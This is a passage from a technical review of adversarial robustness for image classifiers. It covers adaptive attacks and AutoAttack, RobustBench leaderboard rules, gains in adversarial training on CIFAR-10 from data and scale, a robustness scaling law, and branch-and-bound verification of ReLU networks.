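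In the original tests of thermometer encoding, adversarial examples made on a different network lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full knowledge of the defence left it at 80%, which was a warning sign. Athalye and colleagues list others: one-step attacks that beat multi-step ones, random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks do not, and attacks that fail even with no limit on the size of the change. Mądry and colleagues had checked for all of these signs in their own evaluation.

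### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using everything known about how that defence works. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether the better tests had produced better defences. They chose thirteen defences from recent leading conferences, almost all with adaptive tests of their own, and their attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences accepted the results, and the other did not reply.

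Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested, but this does not give a failure rate for defences in general, because they picked papers to illustrate different ideas and left out near-duplicates. But they chose the papers before attacking them and reported every case.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new attack techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others maximised a loss that was poorly matched to misclassification, so even the image with the highest loss could be classified correctly. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, and mostly took plain gradient steps on a better-chosen loss. No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, and the researchers' main conclusion was that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

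They also found that when designers combined their defences with adversarial training, many of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, as had happened with thermometer encoding.

Researchers have continued to make the old mistakes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tests a defence from that year and finds that two existing checks would have exposed its gradient masking. One check, plotting the loss around a picture, showed a surface full of spikes. Much of the spikiness disappeared when the defence's random choices were held fixed.

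### AutoAttack

If a proper test needs an expert for every defence, most defences will never get one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone could run. Its four attacks are:

1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy.
2. Auto-PGD on a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
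3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label, also with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, using the network's output scores and no gradients, for up to 5,000 queries.

Ordinary PGD depends heavily on its step size, which the user has to choose. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the radius and checks its progress at predetermined iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. The only remaining setting is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

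The second loss deals with a different weakness. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the top class's probability so close to 1 that the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin between classes by another gap between scores. With z for the scores, y for the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest scores, the basic form of the loss is

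$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5, and multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change it. One CIFAR-10 network in the study had 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 40.22% under the full AutoAttack.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so it is included for networks whose gradients mislead the other three attacks. One example is the k-winners-take-all defence, which Tramèr and colleagues also broke. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to a picture make the loss change erratically. The three gradient-based attacks reduced this network's accuracy to between 32% and 79%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20%.

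Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks. It found lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. For the remaining network, which had originally been evaluated using PGD with 180 restarts, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results for perturbation limits of 8/255 or 0.031. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against keeping predictions stable under attack.

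| Defence | Published | AutoAttack | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (2017 network) | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.00 |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 3.35 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled pictures | 62.5% | 59.53% | 2.97 |
| Feature-scattering adversarial training | 60.6% | 36.64% | 23.96 |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.25 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 18.50% | 33.90 |
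| Restricting the hidden space | 32.32% | 0.28% | 32.04 |

Most networks trained in the standard way, on examples from PGD or a close relative, lost less than 5 points. The middle rows show that other forms of adversarial training can lose much more. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, which also train on altered pictures but generate them differently, lost about as much as defences of entirely different kinds. At least eight CIFAR-10 networks with published figures above that of the 2017 network fell below it under AutoAttack.

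### RobustBench's rules

*VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every network on its leaderboards for worst-case changes. Croce and colleagues admit only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same picture, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These conditions roughly match the three ways of hiding gradients that Athalye and colleagues had described. Croce and colleagues excluded other defences because no standard attack works reliably on them, and they preferred trustworthy figures to a complete list. Entrants also need a public paper and normally have to supply the trained weights so that the organisers can run the test themselves.

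Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard shows the lowest known accuracy next to AutoAttack's. The software also warns users when Square Attack brings accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient-based attacks. This rule was prompted by the k-winners-take-all network, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Square Attack was run 30 times instead of once.

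In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L-infinity changes of 8/255 had 99 entries, 16 of them listed with a lower accuracy than AutoAttack had measured. Eleven differed by at most 0.13 points, and all eleven were adversarially trained networks that their own authors had tested with an additional attack. The other five differed by 0.37 to 11.10 points, and each involved an unusual component or a mixture of networks. One was an adversarially trained network with an added block based on differential equations. Its accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker computed the changes on the network it was built from.

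Two more of the five use MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after adversarial training. The leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, includes a third network that uses it. The table compares each network with the one it was built from.

| Original network | Original, lowest known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
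| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse appeared to add between one and just over two points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The gain disappeared under BPDA in all three cases, and RobustBench had not issued a warning for any of them.

The leaderboard accepts certified networks but ranks them, like other entries, by their accuracy under attack. Croce and colleagues concentrate on defences without proofs because the real effect of those defences is unclear. In April 2026, one certified entry ranked 92nd, with 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% certified accuracy. Its true robust accuracy lies between the last two figures, which are less than half a point apart. True robust accuracy is not known that precisely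 for any of the adversarially trained networks ranked above it. The leaderboard's rule against randomness excludes randomised smoothing, although Croce and colleagues acknowledge that it provides real guarantees.

### Is survival evidence of robustness?

Agreement between different attacks is stronger evidence for adversarial training than the usual argument, which is that years of attacks have led to only small revisions. On the 2017 CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack's three gradient-based parts left 44.75%, 44.28% and 44.75% accuracy, while Square Attack alone left 53.10%. This gap would be expected if the gradient is informative, because Square Attack doesn't use it. The pattern is different for networks with masked gradients. On one of them, the two versions of Auto-PGD left 89.48% and 0.00%.

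Close agreement between attacks does not give a lower bound on robust accuracy, because attacks that search in similar ways can miss the same adversarial examples. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports a measured accuracy of 90.8% on a sample of CIFAR-10 pictures for a model whose true robust accuracy was below 20%. The gradient masking arose in fully differentiable networks, so banning zero gradients is not enough to exclude it. Croce and colleagues also warn that attack designers repeatedly test their methods on the same one or two networks and may be overfitting to them. When they wrote, the three best attacks on the 2017 CIFAR-10 network were within 0.07 points of each other. This may mean that the attacks have reached the true value, or only that one family of attacks cannot be improved further.

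Counting the surviving networks also overstates the evidence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) included only one or a few forms of adversarial training in its collection of defences, because an attack on one would very likely work on the rest. If so, dozens of adversarially trained entries on a leaderboard are close to a single test of whether a better kind of attack exists. The claim that adversarial training survived also risks being circular. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation failed, and no longer counting them as adversarial training for that reason would make the claim true by definition.

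Because AutoAttack is fixed and public, designers can also keep adjusting a defence until its score rises, and some adjustments will raise the score by obstructing the attack. This can happen unintentionally, and the MeanSparse results are consistent with it. Standard methods can also obstruct attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites work showing that TRADES masks gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and loss weightings. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), networks trained on voting data became so confident that rounding error set their gradients to zero. The researchers also had to modify the standard DLR loss, which needs at least three classes, because these networks chose between only two.

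The figures for plain PGD-trained networks are therefore much better supported than a new figure from AutoAttack alone. Many different attacks have converged on similar figures for these networks, and a large fall would need a new kind of attack. A new defence with an unusual component has no such record, and its figure could easily fall by several points or more.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work tries to make attacking defences less dependent on a few experts. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Their benchmark gives an AI agent the paper and code for each of 51 defence implementations and asks it to produce adversarial examples. The best agent succeeded on 21% of them. Another, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 75% of defences rewritten as teaching exercises but only 13% of those in their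 original research code. The agents used models from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of what current agents could do. They are still relevant to the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which was a judgement about the methods of 2020.

Jung and Szyller look for weak spots that an average over test images hides. They take training images that a reference network places near the boundary between two classes and replace each correct label with the runner-up class. After adversarial training on the altered dataset, they keep the images for which the network has learned the false label, then try to recover the true label with 20 steps of PGD. They call these images canaries.

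A PGD-trained network had 51.31% robust accuracy on test images when canaries made up 1% of its CIFAR-10 training set. At a radius of 8/255, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of the test images that the network had classified correctly, while the attack on the canaries succeeded on 91.10% of the canaries. At half that radius, the canary attack succeeded on 61.13%. A TRADES-trained network had nearly the same robust accuracy, 49.79%, but the canary attack succeeded on only 64.29% of the canaries.

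The 91.10% should not be used to correct the robust accuracy, because a false label on a picture that still looks like its true class should be easy to undo. When Jung and Szyller tested TRADES with canaries chosen at random instead of near a boundary, 52% to 54% still reverted, compared with about 39% for the ordinary attack. So part of the gap comes from the false labels. The difference between PGD training and TRADES is more informative, because the two networks had almost equal robust accuracy but behaved very differently on their weakest examples.

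The same audit on two certified defences never restored a true label within a canary's certified radius. However, the certified radii were smaller on canaries than on ordinary pictures. For a network trained with CROWN-IBP, a certified method based on interval bounds, the average radius was 0.009 on canaries, compared with 0.046 on ordinary pictures.

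## Adversarial training from 46% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The 2017 CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy in its original tests and 44.04% under AutoAttack. By 2024 the best adversarially trained network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, also at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. More than half of the increase came from extra training images and larger networks, and the rest from changes to the loss and the training procedure.

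The table gives the main steps, with the lowest robust accuracy that RobustBench lists for each network. In a name such as WideResNet-34-10, 34 is the number of layers and 10 is how many times wider they are than in a standard residual network.

| Year | Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
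| 2019 | TRADES with extra photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | PGD training, stopped early | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 2021 | Augmentation, weight averaging and 1 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2023 | 50 million better generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

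### TRADES

Hongyang Zhang, Yaodong Yu and colleagues introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They split a network's errors under attack into pictures it gets wrong even without an attack and pictures it gets right until an attacker changes them. For the 2017 network, the first kind makes up 12.86% of pictures and the second 43.10%, for a total error of 55.96% under AutoAttack.

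PGD training doesn't distinguish between the two, because it computes the loss only at the altered picture. TRADES gives each kind of error its own term. If f(x) stands for the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, the training problem is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

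The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is 0 when they are the same. The attacker looks for the change that moves the probabilities furthest from their original values, regardless of the correct label. The weight β sets how much stability matters compared with clean accuracy.

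Suppose a network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on the original picture and 0.6 on the altered one, while a second network gives it 0.6 on both. Both networks have a PGD training loss of 0.51. The two parts of the TRADES loss are 0.11 and 0.23 for the first network, and 0.51 and 0 for the second. With β at 1, the first network has the lower total, 0.33 against 0.51. With β at 5, a typical setting, the first network's total rises to 1.24, while the second's stays at 0.51.

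The TRADES network on the leaderboard shows this trade-off. It misclassifies more unaltered images than the 2017 network, by 2.2 percentage points, but the share of images it classifies correctly when unaltered and incorrectly under attack is 11.3 points lower.

### Robust overfitting

The new loss probably accounts for much less than the full 9-point gain over the 2017 network. A year later, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reached 53.42% with plain PGD training, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Their main change was to stop training earlier.

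Training software usually lowers the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, at a few planned points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how, in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first reduction and then falls significantly as training continues, an effect called robust overfitting. This probably happens because, late in training, the network learns to resist attacks on particular training images in ways that don't carry over to new ones, the same failure to generalise that limited the 2017 CIFAR-10 network.

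Early stopping needs a set of images kept out of training. The researcher attacks these images after each pass through the training data, records the accuracy, and at the end keeps the weights that scored highest. Rice and colleagues found that this simple step matched the gains of nearly all the recent changes to adversarial training, including TRADES. The leaderboard comparison is not exact, because their network is twice as wide as the TRADES one. But a plain PGD-trained ResNet-50 from 2019 also reached 49.25%, so a good part of the 9 points came from doing the same kind of training better.

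### More photographs

Early stopping limits the damage from overfitting but doesn't remove its cause, which is a shortage of training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Yair Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 photographs from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. The photographs had no reliable labels, so the researchers labelled them with an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, then trained a new network on all the images with the TRADES loss. Some of the labels were wrong, but the stability term doesn't use labels, so every photograph could still help train the network to keep its answer constant.

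Their network was slightly smaller than the original TRADES network but reached 59.53%, over 6 points more. In 2020, Sven Gowal and colleagues trained a single large design, WideResNet-70-16, with and without the photographs in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. Its robust accuracy rose from 57.14% to 65.87% when the photographs were included.

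Extra images also increase the gain from using a larger network. *LAS-AT* (2022), a variant of adversarial training that used no extra images, gained 1.35 points by moving from WideResNet-34-10 to WideResNet-70-16. Gowal and colleagues, who used the extra photographs, gained 3.11 points from a similar increase in size.

### Augmentation and generated images

Data augmentation makes new training pictures by altering existing ones. CutMix, for example, pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area. Such methods had done little for adversarial training until Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues combined them with weight averaging in 2021. In weight averaging, the network is tested with a running average of its weights from recent updates. A typical setting keeps 99.5% of the old average at each update and adds 0.5% of the new weights, so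 the average covers roughly the last 200 updates. Averaging alone doesn't prevent robust overfitting, because late in training the weights being averaged have overfitted too.

Rebuffi and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 from 57.14% to 60.07% with CutMix and weight averaging, without using extra images. They then added a million images generated by a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears, and robust accuracy rose to 64.20%.

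The diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, and RobustBench does not count the images it generates as extra data. They add variety but no new photographs, so they probably help by making it harder for the network to memorise its training set. Generated images also help certified networks.

Researchers next asked whether to generate more images or better ones. Gowal and colleagues used 100 million generated images in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), and Zekai Wang and colleagues used 50 million from a newer diffusion model in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). All of these groups trained a WideResNet-70-16, so their results can be compared fairly directly.

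| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Photographs, with CutMix | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 1 million generated, with CutMix | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million generated by the newer model | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The newer pictures gave 4.6 points more than the older ones, with half as many images. The two training procedures weren't identical, but the size of the gap suggests that quality mattered more than quantity. By then, the generated pictures also gave higher clean and robust accuracy than the 500,000 photographs.

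### The 2024 record

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory investigated how far this approach could go. They trained more than 200 networks to measure how robustness depends on network size and on the number and quality of images, then used the results to plan the network that holds the record of 73.71%.

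The record network is a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million weights. Its recipe closely follows that of Zekai Wang and colleagues:

- The training attack takes 10 PGD steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255.
- The loss is TRADES with β at 5, and weight averaging keeps 99.5% of the old average at each update.
- Three generators supplied 100 million pictures each. Training used about 500 million samples in all, so the network saw many of the pictures twice.
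- One real CIFAR-10 image goes in for every seven generated ones.

A training step of this kind takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on a picture. An ordinary step takes the equivalent of about three passes, including the weight update. Here, the ten attack steps take 20, computing the network's output on the unaltered picture for the attack takes one, and the TRADES loss and weight update take six, for a total of 27. The whole training run took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

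Bartoldson and colleagues gained 0.9 of the 3 points over the previous record without using more compute. They found that the previous record network was too large for the number of images it was trained on, so they trained a smaller one, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images and reached 71.59%. More compute added the other 2.1 points. A network they trained on generated images alone reached 71.7%, so at this scale real photographs were hardly needed except to train the image generators.

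### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from the resources that went into it. Here N is the number of weights in the network and D the number of training images. The third quantity, q, is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones. It is 0 for a perfect match, and the seven sets of pictures in the study ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. With the fitted constants filled in, the main formula is

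$$\text{loss} = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third term depends only on image quality, so more compute does not reduce it.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula in two stages. They used 40 runs with the best pictures, combining eight network sizes with five dataset sizes, to find the constants that don't involve quality. They then used three sets of poorer pictures to find the two exponents on 1 + q. The formula also predicted the losses for two sets of pictures that they had left out of the fit. A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

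$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496 \times \text{loss}.$$

For the record network, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.07 and 0.56. Their total of 0.70 corresponds to an accuracy of 73.5%, close to the measured 73.71%, although the PGD attack behind the formula usually gives accuracies about a point higher than AutoAttack does. The third term makes up about four fifths of the predicted loss, so a larger network and more images of the same quality could remove only the remaining fifth.

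If N and D grow without limit and the images are perfect, the loss falls to 0.48 and accuracy levels off just below 90%. With images from the best generator in the study, the same calculation has accuracy levelling off at about 84%.

These limits are much less certain than the prediction for the record network. The largest run used in the fit has a predicted loss of about 0.73, so a loss of 0.48 and the accuracy that the straight line assigns to it are both far outside the data. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complex formula whose lowest possible loss is 0.52, which would put the plateau at about 87%. The spread is wider at a budget of 10²⁵ operations, some 7,000 times what the record network used. For pictures from one of the best generators, their three methods predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, or accuracies of roughly 88%, 80% and 79%. The highest accuracy comes from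 assuming a power law with no plateau.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data of perfect quality. That is about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. They put human performance at 90.46%, slightly above the level where the formula plateaus. With the published constants, the formula gives an accuracy of about 89% at 10³⁰ operations, so the estimate is best read as the compute needed to get close to human performance.

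The estimate applies to this training method and this family of networks. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that further progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better architectures, because scaling alone is impractical.

### Images that no longer fit their label

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacked images really had changed class. The usual evaluation scores every answer against the original label, on the assumption that a change of 8/255 is too small to change an image's class. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 test images that the record network misclassified after AutoAttack had altered them.

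Three members of the research team classified all 2,629 altered images and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, did the same. The three people then classified the original images. On average, they got about 64% of the altered images right, while GPT-4 got 44%. The people's accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals.

The human figure of 90.46% assumes that people would correctly classify all the other 7,371 images, on which the attack failed to fool the network. The claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from this figure. Bartoldson and colleagues also counted invalid images directly. They called an image valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set.

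The lower figure is probably the better estimate of the attack's effect. The participants also mislabelled more than one in ten of the unaltered versions, which suggests that 3 or 4 of the roughly 10 points come from pictures that were already hard to recognise.

In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had made the image look like another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In one, a horse looked like a dog. The other 61% showed no clear object. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. A robust network ignores much of the faint noise that fools an ordinary one, so an attacker has to change features that people also use. The attack used in training can have the same effect, so the network may learn the wrong label from some training images.

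Three people from one laboratory are a small sample, and they knew the purpose of the study. The close match between their 90.46% and the predicted plateau of 90% may also be partly luck. The images they saw were designed to fool one network, which had 73.71% accuracy, and attacks on a better network would produce different images. The study is stronger evidence that such images exist than of how many there are.

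If the count is roughly right, even a classifier that agreed with people on every picture would score below 100% at this radius, because the attacker would sometimes find a picture that people would also put in another class. At 73.71%, though, most of the remaining errors are real, since 1,902 of the 2,629 images that the record network got wrong still showed their original class. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The 79.49% can't be compared with other networks' scores, because this network got every omitted image wrong.

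The same problem affects certified accuracy. If the ball around a picture of a horse contains a picture that people would call a dog, a certificate at 8/255 proves that the network calls the second picture a horse too, whether or not an attack has found it. Certified accuracy counts this as a success, although people would call it an error. A network with 100% certified accuracy at this radius would therefore have to disagree with people on some inputs. Certified accuracies at 8/255 are still far too low for this to limit them, and at 2/255 an attacker has much less room to change what a picture shows.

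### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary pictures, by an amount that depends on which networks are compared. *VanillaBench* compares the networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks for this threat model average 87.49% clean accuracy, 12.01 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.50%. The average gap is 7.59 points when the comparison is with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The ten most robust networks average 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier.

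The averages over all 98 networks mix very different cases. The largest gap, 54.77 points, is for the only network on the list with a certified accuracy, which did not get its robustness from adversarial training in the usual sense. At the other extreme, four entries lost little clean accuracy, keeping about 90% or more, but have less than 2% robust accuracy. More than half of the matches by design are also approximate, because nobody has published the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

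The record network's clean accuracy of 93.68% is 5.8 points below the best ordinary classifier, but only 1.1 points below the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench lists for comparison. The 1.1-point gap understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, since the ordinary network is smaller and was trained without generated images. The 5.8-point gap overstates the loss to the extent that the best ordinary classifiers use better architectures.

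Training on generated images has reduced the loss of clean accuracy while raising robustness. Between 2019 and 2024, clean accuracy rose from 84.92% for TRADES to 93.68% for the network with the record robust accuracy. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can raise clean accuracy more, to 95.23% in one case, but that system's robust accuracy was 68.06%. The loss remains large on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the clean accuracy of the ten most robust networks is on average 21.2 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

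Adversarial training also has drawbacks that clean accuracy doesn't measure. Croce and colleagues tested several networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, Carmon and colleagues' network 31.1%, and Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case, and adversarial training helps on average across the common kinds of image damage in the same test collection.

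### Attempts to pass 74%

No result published by mid-2026 has convincingly passed 74%. VanillaBench, from July 2026, notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. *MeanSparse* (2024) introduced an operation that suppresses small variations of a network's internal features around their average values. VanillaBench ranks the record network with this operation added first, based on its AutoAttack figure, but the gain from the operation disappeared under BPDA.

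Kai Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports a higher figure for another addition to the same network. Wang's version scores each class by how far a picture's features are from a typical example of that class, instead of using the ordinary weighted sum of features. It builds these typical examples from both the training set and the other pictures the network is processing at the time. In Wang's tests, the original network had 74.1% robust accuracy, the highest of the CIFAR-10 networks the study started from. The addition raised this to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

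The 76.4% is not comparable with the figures on RobustBench. Wang acknowledges that the design obscures gradients, and therefore attacks it through two substitute networks that are easier to attack, along with Square Attack. Attacks through substitutes may miss adversarial examples that a better adapted attack would find. The network's prediction for an image can also depend on the other images in the batch, so its measured robustness may not hold when the images are grouped differently.

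## Trying to prove that an adversarially trained network is robust

The 73.71% at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, and adversarial training does not provide a lower bound. But a verifier needs only the trained weights, so anyone can try to prove that a network is robust after it has been adversarially trained. For networks with at most a few thousand units, such proofs have confirmed most of the accuracy that remained under attack. They confirm much less for larger networks.

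### Counting the cases

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. When the on/off state of every unit is fixed, each class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and its worst case is easy for a verifier to compute. But units can switch on or off as the picture changes. Within a given radius of a picture, a unit is stable if its input always has the same sign, and unstable if the sign can vary. With k unstable units, there are up to 2^k on/off combinations to consider.

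*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) cites proofs that exact verification is NP-hard, so this growth is probably unavoidable in the worst case. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network once, but no known type of certificate for the absence of adversarial examples is always short.

Branch-and-bound verifiers try to avoid checking most of the cases. They first compute a bound for the whole ball. If that bound is inconclusive, they pick an unstable unit, treat "on" and "off" as separate branches, and bound each one. They drop any branch that the bound proves safe and split the others again. When no unstable units are left, the answer is exact.

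To bound a branch, the verifier replaces each remaining unstable unit with a simpler region. If the unit's input z can range from l (below 0) to u (above 0), then

$$\max(0,z)\;\le\;\text{output}\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

This region is a triangle on a graph of output against input. If l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, the triangle includes every output from 0 to 0.1 at z = 0, where the true output is 0.

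Take a tiny network with two pixels, and let x and y be the changes to them, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The score for the wrong class minus the score for the right class is

$$s=\max(0,\,x+y)+\max(0,\,x-y)-0.25.$$

The picture is safe if s is always negative. Both units have inputs from −0.2 to 0.2, so both are unstable and there are four cases.

| Branch | Upper bound on s | Highest value | Result |
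|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ball | x − 0.05 | 0.05 | Undecided |
| First unit off | (x − y)/2 − 0.15 | −0.05 | Safe |
| First unit on | 1.5x + 0.5y − 0.15 | 0.05 | Undecided |
| First on, second off | x + y − 0.25 | −0.05 | Safe |
| Both on | 2x − 0.25 | −0.05 | Safe |

The proof needs three finished branches instead of four because one bound settles both cases in which the first unit is off. Proofs for real networks require far larger savings. In a PGD-trained MNIST network with 4,804 units, Tjeng and colleagues found an average of 546 unstable units per picture at a radius of 0.1, which allows about 10^164 combinations. Their solver explored an average of 750 branches per picture, with no branching needed for at least half of the pictures and more than 50,000 branches for the hardest one.

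A verifier can also split the ball into smaller boxes. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this method for control problems, where a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The method suits networks with few inputs. Halving the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 picture once would give 2^3,072 boxes, so verifiers for image classifiers split units instead.

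### Exact answers for small networks

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) gave the first proof that PGD training had made a network more robust, in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They trained two copies of an MNIST network with three layers of 24 units, one normally and one with PGD. For each of ten digits and each of the nine wrong labels, they searched for the nearest adversarial example with Reluplex, a complete verifier. Reluplex can determine whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance, so they repeatedly narrowed the range until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001.

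Of the 90 searches, 35 finished on both networks. In these, PGD training raised the average L-infinity distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The 35 may not be typical, since they had to be easy enough to finish on the ordinary network. If we use the best example found so far for each unfinished search, the averages over all 90 are 0.061 and 0.203, a factor of 3.3. In 7 of the 35 searches, however, the nearest adversarial example was closer after PGD training, by 12.8% on average.

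Carlini and colleagues also compared these distances with those found by a strong gradient-based attack. On both networks, the attack's adversarial examples were about 12% further away than the nearest ones. If PGD training had only masked the gradient, the attack should have done worse on the PGD-trained network than on the other.

Reluplex finished 81 of the 90 searches on the PGD-trained network and only 38 on the ordinary one, and the researchers could not explain why. On this evidence, adversarially trained networks are easier to verify than undefended ones. Their reputation for being hard to verify comes from comparison with networks from certified training.

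Tjeng and colleagues worked with larger networks by writing verification as a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable unit gets a variable a, which is 0 or 1, and its output must satisfy

$$\text{output}\ge 0,\qquad \text{output}\ge z,\qquad \text{output}\le u\,a,\qquad \text{output}\le z-l\,(1-a).$$

If a is 0, the first and third conditions force the output to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force it to equal z. A commercial solver then branches on these variables. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle again.

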